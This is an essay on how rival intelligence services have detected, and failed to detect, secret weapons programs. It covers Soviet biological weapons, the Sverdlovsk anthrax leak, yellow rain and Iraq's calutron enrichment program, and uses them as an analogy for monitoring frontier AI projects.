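# Rival intelligence services as detectors and exposers of dangerous weapons programs and AI projects

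## What detecting and exposing a secret program involves

Governments have often built weapons in secret, and their rivals have used intelligence services to try to find them. These are state agencies that gather information other states want to hide. During and after the Cold War, they searched for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the Soviet Union, South Africa, Iraq, Iran and elsewhere. Sometimes a government announced what its service had found, and inspections, sanctions or military action followed. In other cases the finding was wrong or came years late, or the government kept it quiet.

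Companies and governments in several countries, above all the United States and China, run frontier AI projects, which aim to build AI that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of the day. Some people argue that the world is safer when several states do this than when only one does, because each will watch the others. They expect that a state that found a dangerous project abroad would expose it, and that the public outcry would force the project to slow down or stop. Their argument depends on whether rival states will use their intelligence services to discover each other's dangerous AI projects and then publicise them, as states have sometimes done with weapons programs.

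A project can be dangerous because it is reckless or because its AI system is misaligned. A project is reckless if the people running it accept a serious risk of catastrophe for everyone else in order to move faster, for instance by skipping safety tests or giving a system wide powers before anyone understands how it behaves. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Reckless decisions leave traces in memos, schedules and staff complaints, which a spy could obtain. Misalignment is a property of the system itself, and if the developers don't know about it, a spy won't find it in their documents.

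### How services collect intelligence

*What is Intelligence?*, the official US summary of the field from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists six kinds of collection: human sources, intercepted signals, imagery, geospatial analysis, physical measurements and published material. Investigators looking for a weapons program also rely heavily on records of what the suspect state has bought and on dust from sites where the work may have taken place.

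A human source is a spy, defector, exile or insider who passes on information. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, draws on three decades in US government service to argue that in many cases only human sources can get close enough to the people or the buildings to learn what is going on. An insider can explain what a laboratory is for and what the leadership has decided, which photographs cannot show. But insiders are hard to find and recruit, and some of them lie. Lies are harder to catch when an allied service runs the source and passes on only the reports, because the receiving service cannot easily check the source. The usual cautionary example is "Curveball", an informant whom German intelligence handled and whose false claims about Iraqi biological weapons the US government repeated before the Iraq war.

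Intercepted signals include phone calls, messages, radar emissions and the data that a missile sends back during a test flight. Intercepts can include people discussing a program in their own words, but strong encryption removes most of that value, as does talking face to face.

Satellites can photograph any country without its consent. Together with signals interception and other remote sensing, they make up what arms-control treaties call national technical means. Satellite images can show new construction, traffic, security fences and a reactor's cooling tower, but not what is under a roof. Syria hid a reactor near Al-Kibar inside an ordinary-looking building with no cooling tower or external cables.

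India's nuclear tests of May 1998 show how a careful state can defeat spies, intercepts and satellites at once. American intelligence already knew the test site well, having followed preparations for a test there in 1995. But according to Hansen, workers at the site buried the cables, spread camouflage netting and did as much as they could at night or when no satellite was overhead. They returned the vehicles to the same places before morning. The weapons establishment communicated in encrypted digital messages, and the US National Security Agency got no relevant intercepts. The CIA apparently recruited no one who knew about the tests. Indian officials meanwhile assured American diplomats that they had no plans to test. Some accounts say that satellites did photograph unusual activity in early May and that analysts were slow to look at the pictures.

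Procurement records help because most secret programs need to buy things abroad. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the Syrian atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can serve as radiation shielding, between 2002 and 2006. Syria later said that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after an air strike destroyed the suspected reactor. A mismatch like that gives investigators a reason to ask questions, but it seldom settles the matter because so many of the goods have both civilian and weapons uses. A state that makes its own parts also leaves fewer of these records.

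Environmental samples come closest to physical proof. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material. After visits in 2019 and 2020, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared. The particles were good evidence that nuclear material had been there, but they did not show who had brought it or why, and the agency went on pressing Iran for explanations. Sampling also requires someone to reach the site, which a spy service can rarely arrange.

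Intelligence collection works better against some weapons than others. In 2005, the US commission that examined the Iraq intelligence failure concluded in *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* that traditional collection worked poorly or not at all against biological weapons. A senior CIA official told the commission that his division knew no more about the threat than it had five years before, and would know even less in another five. Part of the reason, according to the commission's *Overview of the Report*, is that the equipment has ordinary commercial uses and the facilities can be small and easy to hide.

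Analysts also had little expertise in biological weapons to draw on. They could consult thousands of Americans who ran nuclear programs about a foreign nuclear program, but the last American offensive biological program had ended 35 years earlier. With little evidence, analysts fell back on assumptions. These produced a false alarm in Iraq, where analysts judged that a program existed when it did not, and contributed to a miss in Afghanistan, where the agencies were unaware of how ambitious al-Qaeda's biological work had been.

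### What the two main treaties allow

Spying happens with or without a treaty, but treaties determine what counts as a violation and whether anyone may inspect for one. The two treaties that matter most for the historical cases differ sharply on inspections.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 members. The ban depends on purpose. A state may grow anthrax for vaccine research, in amounts the research can justify, but not for a weapon, so even a visitor to the laboratory might be unsure whether the work was allowed. The Convention has no inspection system, so no outsider has a right to visit. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations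 or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the inquiry. The Soviet Union, one of those five, violated the Convention from the time it took effect until the Soviet state dissolved.

Members are still negotiating over this gap. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a report on the talks in Geneva, the working group had agreed on most of a draft by August 2026 and had five working days left, in December, before its mandate ran out. On verification, delegates were still drafting a list of topics that future discussions might cover.

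Article II of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, forbids states without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. Article III requires those states to accept safeguards, the declarations, accounting and inspections that the IAEA uses to check civilian nuclear activity. Much of this resembles a bank audit. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where, and inspectors check the records against the stock, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. According to Baker, the agency aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material, and it counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Critics think a bomb could need much less.

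Inspectors learn little about undeclared sites by auditing declared nuclear material. Around 1990, Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret facilities while inspectors visited the known ones. Governments responded by drafting the Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, a state under the Protocol must supply much more information and open more places to inspectors, usually on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may also take environmental samples beyond the declared sites.

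The agency still has no method of its own for searching a whole country. Baker finds that it learns of suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence services, which he judges irreplaceable. In return, the inspectors lend credibility to the services' claims. A spy agency's documents may be forgeries, and its government usually has a stake in the outcome, so an accusation based entirely on such material would persuade few other states. An inspector can visit the site and publish a result.

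The system is large, but it doesn't cover all states equally. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities in 2024. According to an EU (2026) statement to the agency's board, the IAEA was able to conclude for 2025 that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, with nothing hidden. It was still evaluating another 63 states that had the Protocol in force. In the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the agency checks only selected facilities, under voluntary arrangements. These five include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

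### From detection to effect

A rival's intelligence service can act as a public check on a secret program only if five things happen in turn.

The first step is detection, in which the service obtains evidence that a secret program or site exists. The next is recognition, in which analysts correctly work out what the evidence shows, including how large and dangerous the program is. Analysts can easily misread the evidence. Hansen writes that before India's first nuclear test in 1974, American intelligence knew of drilling at the test site but took it for a search for water or oil. The detection lag is the time between the start of a program and a rival's recognition of it, and a long lag can make a correct finding useless.

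Then the government has to decide to expose the program, which means making the finding public with enough detail for others to judge it. Governments have many reasons to hold back. Publication may reveal the source, who may then go to prison or worse. Hansen says one reason states have a patchy record of sharing intelligence with the IAEA is that they want it to expose their enemies without disturbing their other interests. In April 2008 the agency's head complained that the United States and Israel had been slow to tell him about the suspected Syrian reactor, which Israel had bombed the year before.

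After a finding is published, other governments have to believe it, and their belief has to affect the program. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties for violations, so member states decide whether and how to respond once the IAEA reports one. A finding can also affect a program without being published. In 1982 India's foreign secretary learned in Washington that the Americans knew about preparations for two nuclear tests. He warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that there would be trouble, and she cancelled the tests. A private message like this can stop a program, but outsiders learn nothing from it and can't press for further action.

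Some invented numbers show how quickly a chain like this loses strength. Suppose that a service has a 0.8 chance of detecting a given program. If it does, its analysts have a 0.7 chance of recognising what they have found. If they succeed, the government has a 0.5 chance of publishing, and if it publishes, other states have a 0.6 chance of believing it. The chance of a credible exposure is the product:

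0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.168

For this imaginary service, the combined chance is about 17 percent, not counting whether exposure changes what the program does. Nobody has measured these chances for a real service, and they surely vary a great deal from case to case, but the arithmetic shows where the losses fall. Perfect detection would raise the result only to 21 percent. If detection stayed at 0.8 and the government published every time, the result would double to about 34 percent. So a service can be very good at detecting secret programs and still fail as a public check.

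Several rival services are more likely to expose a program than one, as defenders of the many-watchers argument would point out, because only one has to succeed. If three rivals each have the same 17 percent chance and work independently, the chance that at least one produces a credible exposure is 1 − 0.832³, or about 42 percent. I would not rely on that figure, because it depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Allied services trade reports, so one dishonest informant can mislead several of them at once. They all face the same camouflage and encryption, and their governments may share the same reasons for keeping quiet. If all three rely on one informant, the true figure could be little better than 17 percent.

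## Soviet biological weapons, 1972 to 1992

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 while it was enlarging its biological weapons program. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the program dated from the 1920s, and no country has run a larger or more advanced one. Western governments suspected for years that Moscow was cheating, but they learned how large the program was only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists defected.

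### Weapons work inside a civilian industry

Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government created in April 1974 to run research institutes and factories. Officially it belonged to the civilian medical industry, and by the late 1980s it controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. By one account it employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Some of its scientists bred antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria, and others worked on smallpox and anthrax. The British microbiologist David Kelly, who later inspected many of the sites, places Biopreparat at the edge of the weapons program in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). In his account, it supplied expertise and a respectable front to military laboratories that outsiders have never entered.

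From above, a Biopreparat plant looked like a civilian factory because most of its work was civilian. Soviet planners had started building the factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk in the late 1950s. The factories made ordinary microbiological products in peacetime and would switch to weapons agents in a war. Growing anthrax takes much the same tanks, pipes and power supply as growing microbes for antibiotics. A plant that is waiting for a wartime order also has no stockpile for a satellite to photograph. The signs of weapons work were indoors, where American and British inspectors who visited Berdsk, Omutninsk and a third site at Pokrov in 1993 and 1994 found large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and room for lines that would fill weapons.

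Even some of the people in charge did not know at first that they were working on weapons. In 1974 a general offered Vladimir Pasechnik, a 37-year-old Leningrad scientist, his own biotechnology institute and as much money as he wanted. Pasechnik expected to work on vaccines. By his account, he realised only after the laboratory opened in 1981 that he had joined a weapons program.

Kelly writes that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence suggesting that the Soviet Union had begun an offensive program after the Convention took effect in 1975. In 1986 the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) published a pamphlet charging that the Soviet effort was far bigger than any peaceful purpose could justify. But *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, concludes that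 the American charges of the 1980s understated the problem. Western services had good reason to think that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, and they knew of a few suspect military sites, but they lacked a credible account of what the program was making and how big it was.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The best evidence before 1989 came from an accidental anthrax leak at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone there removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours before anyone noticed. Spores drifted over the southern part of the city on 2 April 1979, a date scientists worked out much later. The first victim they could trace fell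 ill on 4 April, new cases appeared until mid-May, and at least 66 people died.

Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Health workers vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and police shot stray dogs. Posters warned residents against uninspected meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

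No Western government noticed the Sverdlovsk accident at the time. In October 1979 a Russian-language émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident somewhere in Russia. The CIA had heard a similar rumour from an émigré, but judged that month that it had too little evidence to blame the deaths on an illegal store of germs. American analysts went back to the previous spring's satellite images and signals intercepts only after more detailed press reports appeared in early 1980. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. They had held this evidence for most of a year without examining it because they had no reason to look at Sverdlovsk.

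In March 1980 the US Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee concluded, in its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, that an accident at the military facility had caused the outbreak. The committee also reasoned that so many victims implied more anthrax than vaccine research or any other peaceful work would need, and inferred a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons program. The State Department dissented from that inference. It accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing them.

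Within days the accusation was on the front page of the *New York Times*. The Soviet news agency Tass replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying", which attributed the outbreak to natural anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story for more than a decade. At first they admitted to few deaths or none. By 1988 they were describing 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin infections, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases.

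### Why some scientists believed the Soviet story

The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time campaigner against biological weapons, to review its evidence, but he was not persuaded. Most of the intelligence was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and he doubted that the sources knew enough about anthrax. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had seen nothing unusual. The deaths had also gone on for nearly two months, although scientists then believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days. American analysts explained this by supposing that people first inhaled the spores and later ate meat from animals that the same cloud had infected. This was a reasonable guess, but it meant accepting part of the Soviet explanation.

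Meselson pressed Moscow for access and in 1986 got an invitation to meet doctors who had treated the victims. In April 1988 he brought Soviet medical officials to the United States to present their case, and he called the tainted-meat account "completely plausible". He defended it again before a Senate committee in 1989. Some other scientists argued more narrowly that even if spores had escaped from Compound 19, the laboratory might have been working on defences, which the Convention allows.

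The intelligence agencies had decent objections to the tainted-meat explanation. In the memo *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, the senior intelligence officer David Einsel (1988) went through the Soviet figures and found them odd. About two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. A family that buys bad meat generally shares it, so exposure at work fitted the pattern much better. The whole Soviet Union normally had about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year, and the Soviet government was now claiming 79 from one outbreak. Soviet doctors explained the excess of men by saying that the head of the household got the largest portion of meat.

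Yet Einsel agreed that the Soviet version was plausible to someone without access to secret intelligence. He also advised that the government could say little in public beyond what the DIA had published in 1986. So the people best placed to challenge the Soviet story could not show their evidence, and the scientists whose support would have mattered abroad could not check it.

### How the field study settled the cause

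The dispute ended after the Soviet Union collapsed. In June 1992 and August 1993, Meselson took a team of American and Russian researchers to the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team rebuilt the records that the KGB had taken. They started from a list of 68 dead whose families the Russian government was compensating, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and notes from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. Local pathologists had secretly kept autopsy samples, which showed the damage that inhaled anthrax does inside the chest.

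The team then mapped where 66 patients would have been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of the locations were in a strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip were army reservists who had attended classes inside it, beginning on 2 April. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind blew along that line for most of 2 April and hardly ever for the rest of the month.

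A single release could also explain the late deaths, including cases that began more than a month afterward, because experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. The dead livestock, which had seemed to support the contaminated-meat explanation, had been downwind of the same leak.

The team could not settle how much anthrax had escaped, and the answer mattered for the legal charge. A large release would point to weapons production, while a tiny one could have come from vaccine work. In one calculation, Meselson and colleagues began with a factory workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind where about 2 percent of the staff died. They estimated that a dose of nine spores would kill 2 percent of the people who inhaled it. Their model of the plume implied that a worker there breathed in about 2.25 of every billion spores released, which gives

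9 ÷ (2.25 × 10⁻⁹) = 4 × 10⁹ spores,

or a few milligrams. Another assumption about how people respond to small doses raised the figure 150-fold, to nearly a gram. The DIA had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times as much. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's numbers. A later defector supported their side by saying that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

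### Yellow rain

In September 1981, while the argument over Sverdlovsk continued, the US government made a second accusation. Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union's allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died. A laboratory had also found the toxins in a leaf and stem from Cambodia, and American officials later added blood and other samples as evidence. A CIA estimate of February 1982 concluded that the Soviet Union had developed the toxins and supplied them to Lao and Vietnamese forces, and that the attacks had killed thousands of people since at least 1976.

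Unlike the Sverdlovsk charge, this one had physical evidence behind it. Scientists outside the government could test that evidence, and it held up poorly. A British defence laboratory looked for the toxins in its own samples and found none. The yellow spots on the leaves consisted mostly of pollen, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee biologist, proposed that the spots were bee faeces. In 1984 they went to Thailand and watched giant honeybees leave their nests in swarms and shower the ground with yellow droppings, flying too high for people below to notice them easily. This work removed the main physical evidence for a toxin weapon, though it did not prove that nobody had attacked the Hmong, many of whom had certainly suffered in the war. Washington never formally withdrew the charge, but Wampler and Blanton describe it as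 unsubstantiated.

An outsider in the mid-1980s would have had trouble judging which of the two charges, yellow rain or Sverdlovsk, was sound. The same agencies made both against the Soviet Union when relations were bad, and the Reagan administration was using both to argue that Moscow broke its treaties. Meselson rightly doubted the yellow rain charge, but he was wrong to doubt the one about Sverdlovsk. According to Wampler and Blanton, the failure of the yellow rain charge probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk.

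Scientists resolved the two disputes at different speeds in large part because they had different access to the evidence. Any competent laboratory could test leaves from Laos and Thailand, and researchers could visit the Thai forest. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and its autopsy samples stayed hidden until the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Two defectors and a private protest

Pasechnik had grown unhappy with his work by the mid-1980s and began planning to leave in 1988, but the authorities had never let him travel abroad. In 1989 they sent him to France to sign a contract for laboratory equipment. He went to the British embassy in Paris instead. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the defection to late October 1989.

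Pasechnik told the British that Biopreparat's civilian work was a front, that the system was enormous and that its scientists were genetically engineering new pathogens. His own institute had about 400 staff and had worked on spreading plague from cruise missiles. By some accounts the program was ten times the size Western services had suspected. He could also describe particular buildings, which gave later inspectors something to check. The British learned this because Pasechnik decided to talk and the Soviet government happened to let him out of the country, not from a satellite or a spy they had placed inside the program.

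Britain passed the news to Washington quietly, and neither government went public. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December and did not raise it. The Berlin Wall had fallen three weeks earlier, and Hoffman notes that other matters were pressing, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power. Kelly also writes that the political turmoil limited how hard the two governments could push. A public scandal might have damaged a Soviet leader they wanted to deal with, and a private approach gave him a chance to stop the program without humiliation.

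On 14 May 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. Secretary of State James Baker followed up three days later by handing the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the program during a limousine ride to a monastery. President Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June.

Hoffman obtained internal Soviet papers that describe the Soviet side of these events. In December 1989, officials agreed to keep telling the story that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. In January the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier denial, and the diplomats backed down within a day. The day after the protest in May, the Politburo member responsible for military industry wrote Gorbachev a selective account of the program.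 When Shevardnadze met Baker on 1 August, his talking points still read, "We have no biological weapons."

Private pressure led Gorbachev to let American and British experts visit Biopreparat sites, which ten years of public accusation had not done. They saw four sites in January 1991. The months of negotiation beforehand gave the staff time to clean up and prepare cover stories, but the experts went home more suspicious than before. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories by claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff said that they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that milling machines were for grinding salt.

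The second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, had been Biopreparat's first deputy director from 1988 and left for the United States in 1992. His job had given him a wider view than Pasechnik's. He had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, and he could explain what the inspectors had seen and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived them. With two insiders from different levels of the organisation, Western governments could check one account against the other, which they had never been able to do with the rumours from Sverdlovsk.

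### The Russian admission and the inspections

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told Bush privately that the American charges were true, and he said so in public that spring. In April he banned the program by decree and promised pensions to the families of the Sverdlovsk dead. He complained that the military had tried to hide the work from him. He said that after the accident the security chief had ordered the production facilities scrapped, but that the laboratories had moved elsewhere.

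In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that became known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, and the other two agreed to allow visits in return. According to Kelly, who took part in all the visits, American and British teams went to Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, for the second time, Obolensk in late 1993 and early 1994. The teams confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places he knew. Obolensk destroyed or dismantled some equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk turned to other uses, although Kelly is unsure how much of this the inspections caused. Russia was short of money, and some institutes had to find civilian work anyway.

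The teams never got into the military laboratories. Talks on access stalled over rules about notice, site boundaries and how many visits each side could make. Russia demanded equal access to Western plants, including two owned by the drug company Pfizer. Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before Pfizer let the Russians in. Kelly believes the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the whole Convention. The process faded out after an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, which Washington did not answer. Russia never gave a full account of its past program, and many of the scientists who had run Biopreparat's institutes kept their posts.

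By 1992, no one had yet understood the full size of the Soviet effort. After the Sverdlovsk accident, Moscow had built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials learned the plant's full extent only when newly independent Kazakhstan let them visit in 1995.

### How late the recognition came

If the expanded program began with Biopreparat in April 1974 and recognition came with Pasechnik in late October 1989, the detection lag was about fifteen and a half years. Counting from March 1975, when the treaty took effect, shortens it by eleven months. A more generous count, from April 1974 to March 1980, when American analysts correctly blamed Compound 19, gives just under six years. But they had identified only one of dozens of sites, and the program kept growing for another decade.

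Recognition was the weakest stage. Detection partly worked, since satellites and intercepts had recorded the emergency at Sverdlovsk and analysts had suspected the facility for years. Exposure came early, and the public charges of 1980 and 1986 were largely right, but they contained too little that an outsider could verify, so they failed to convince. When the British and American governments finally had a convincing witness in Pasechnik, they chose not to publish his account, and he did not speak publicly until 1993.

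The effect on the program is harder to judge. The accident and the outcry that followed did not stop anthrax production, which moved to Kazakhstan. The private protest gained investigators some access, but Kelly doubts that such an investigation could have happened earlier. The partial shutdown was due in large part to the collapse of the Soviet state.

### Reports about Russian sites since 2024

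The military side of the program remains under suspicion. In 2021 the US government assessed that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons program. In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published satellite images of construction at Sergiyev Posad-6, a restricted site near Moscow where Soviet military scientists had once tried to make weapons from smallpox and Ebola, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*. The images showed ten new buildings totaling more than 250,000 square feet. Several looked like laboratories for very dangerous pathogens, though an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the purpose of the expansion unclear. Russian officials say the work is for protection against bioterrorism and pandemics, according to Grey Dynamics, an intelligence consultancy, and a defensive laboratory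 would need the same kind of building.

In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service publicised a second site, on a reservoir island in the Tver region northwest of Moscow, where it claimed Russia runs a secret biological laboratory complex (Mukhina 2026, *Intelligence*). Journalists have since supplied some independent support. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* links the facility to an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. Radio Svoboda's *Биологи в военной форме* ("Biologists in Military Uniform") dates the facility's construction to 2021–2025 and identifies its head as a military man.

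Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious interest in the accusation, which mirrors false Russian claims about laboratories in Ukraine. A spokesman for Ukraine's intelligence service said only that the laboratory may be conducting research related to biological weapons, according to NV's *HUR*. Commercial satellites and investigative reporters have made it far easier than in 1979 to show the public that such a site exists, but finding out what the scientists inside are doing still seems to require someone who has worked there.

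## Iraq's weapons programs, 1981 to 2003

Western intelligence services misjudged Iraq twice in about twelve years, in opposite directions. Before the Gulf War of 1991 they missed most of a nuclear weapons program that employed thousands of people. Before the American-led invasion of 2003 they were convinced that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most American agencies thought it was also rebuilding its nuclear program. Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear program.

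### From Osirak to secret enrichment

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad, because Israel expected Iraq to make plutonium for bombs there. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran Iraq's nuclear program, later told UN inspectors that Iraq had obeyed every safeguards rule at the reactor. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay, reports his account that the government had lost $750 million in hard currency and switched from reactors to uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 until the material can fuel a bomb. By his account, the work would also give Iraq factories and trained staff that ordinary industry could use.

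Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. An earlier incident, described by Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (2008), complicates that view. In 1979, Jaffar sent an Iraqi engineer to CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva, to ask how it had built a very large magnet. Gsponer, a physicist there, concluded that Iraq wanted such magnets for enriching uranium. The engineer's questions suggest that Iraq was looking into enrichment two years before the bombing, though they don't establish that it had a weapons program.

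Either way, the attack left outsiders with less to watch, because Iraq had lost a reactor that everyone knew about and was now working in buildings that no inspector visited. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

By 1991 Iraq had spent perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion on its nuclear program and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. It had looked into five ways of enriching uranium but dropped one, gaseous diffusion, partly because officials feared that buying the equipment would attract attention abroad. Most of the effort went into electromagnetic separation, with gas centrifuges as the other main route.

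### Why an old method escaped notice

Electromagnetic separation uses a machine called a calutron. It gives uranium atoms an electric charge, shoots them through a vacuum and bends their path with a magnet. The lighter atoms turn more tightly. If all the atoms start with the same energy, the radius of the path varies with the square root of the atom's mass, so the ratio between the paths of uranium-235 and uranium-238 is

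√(235 ÷ 238) ≈ 0.994.

Iraq's larger calutrons bent the beam around a radius of about one metre. The lighter uranium atoms follow a radius about 6 millimetres smaller than the heavier ones, so after half a circle the two land about 13 millimetres apart and can be collected in separate pockets. Each machine produces very little, so a bomb requires dozens of them and a great deal of electricity. The United States used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and abandoned them once gaseous diffusion worked.

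Western experts assumed that nobody would go back to such a wasteful process. Davis and Kay call this a major error by the intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent specialists. Even after inspectors began to uncover the machines, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had used the process. But Iraq had cheap hydroelectric power and did not need to make a profit. Its engineers started from published American wartime data and added modern computer controls, which kept the machines running more of the time.

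The purchases revealed little, because export controls did not cover the parts. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings, and Iraqi workshops cut them to their final shape. The main plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, got its electricity through an underground line. It had no air defences or rings of fencing, but the army had instead closed off the whole surrounding area.

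Western services were meanwhile tracking Iraq's centrifuge program well. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who became deputy leader of the IAEA's inspection team in Iraq, recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the team's centrifuge specialists had followed Iraq's purchases so closely that they arrived looking for individual machines by serial number. This success may even have made the larger failure to detect more likely, since analysts who had found one enrichment program had less reason to look for another.

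Erkman and colleagues suspect that Western governments knew about the calutrons and kept quiet because an Iraqi bomb program was politically useful to them. The bombing of Tarmiya is hard to reconcile with that, because a government that knew what the site was would hardly have waited to send heavy bombers. American planners thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant, and early in the war one aircraft, diverted from another mission, hit its largest building with a few rockets. The Americans sent heavy bombers only after reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out.

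### What inspectors found in 1991

On 16 January 1991, just before the air campaign began, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty, sixteen of which they classed as main facilities, according to FAS's *Early Western Assessments*. Allied aircraft never attacked the centrifuge factory at Al Furat because the Pentagon had taken it for a general industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). The IAEA knew even less. Its inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year, but the buildings they entered took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Iraq was building calutrons elsewhere on the site.

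Analysts had done better on timing. Before the war, they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before 1995 without significant foreign help. Afterwards, the IAEA judged that Iraq could have built one in another two or three years, by 1993 or 1994. Iraq may have needed even longer. The Tarmiya plant had room for 70 large calutrons, enough to produce material for one or two bombs a year, but only eight were running when the war began. Iraq declared that the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, whereas a bomb takes kilograms enriched to around 90 percent.

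Iraq also planned a faster route to a bomb, so any forecast based on Tarmiya was unreliable. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraqi officials later admitted planning to seize the highly enriched fuel from their research reactors after the IAEA's routine inspection in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. Inspectors had been counting this fuel for years.

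The ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to enter any site, see any document and question anyone. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found buildings that Iraqi workers had stripped and in some cases wrecked further after the bombing. Tarmiya puzzled the inspectors because Iraq said the site made electrical transformers, but it had a power supply big enough for heavy industry and long rows of identical electrical cabinets.

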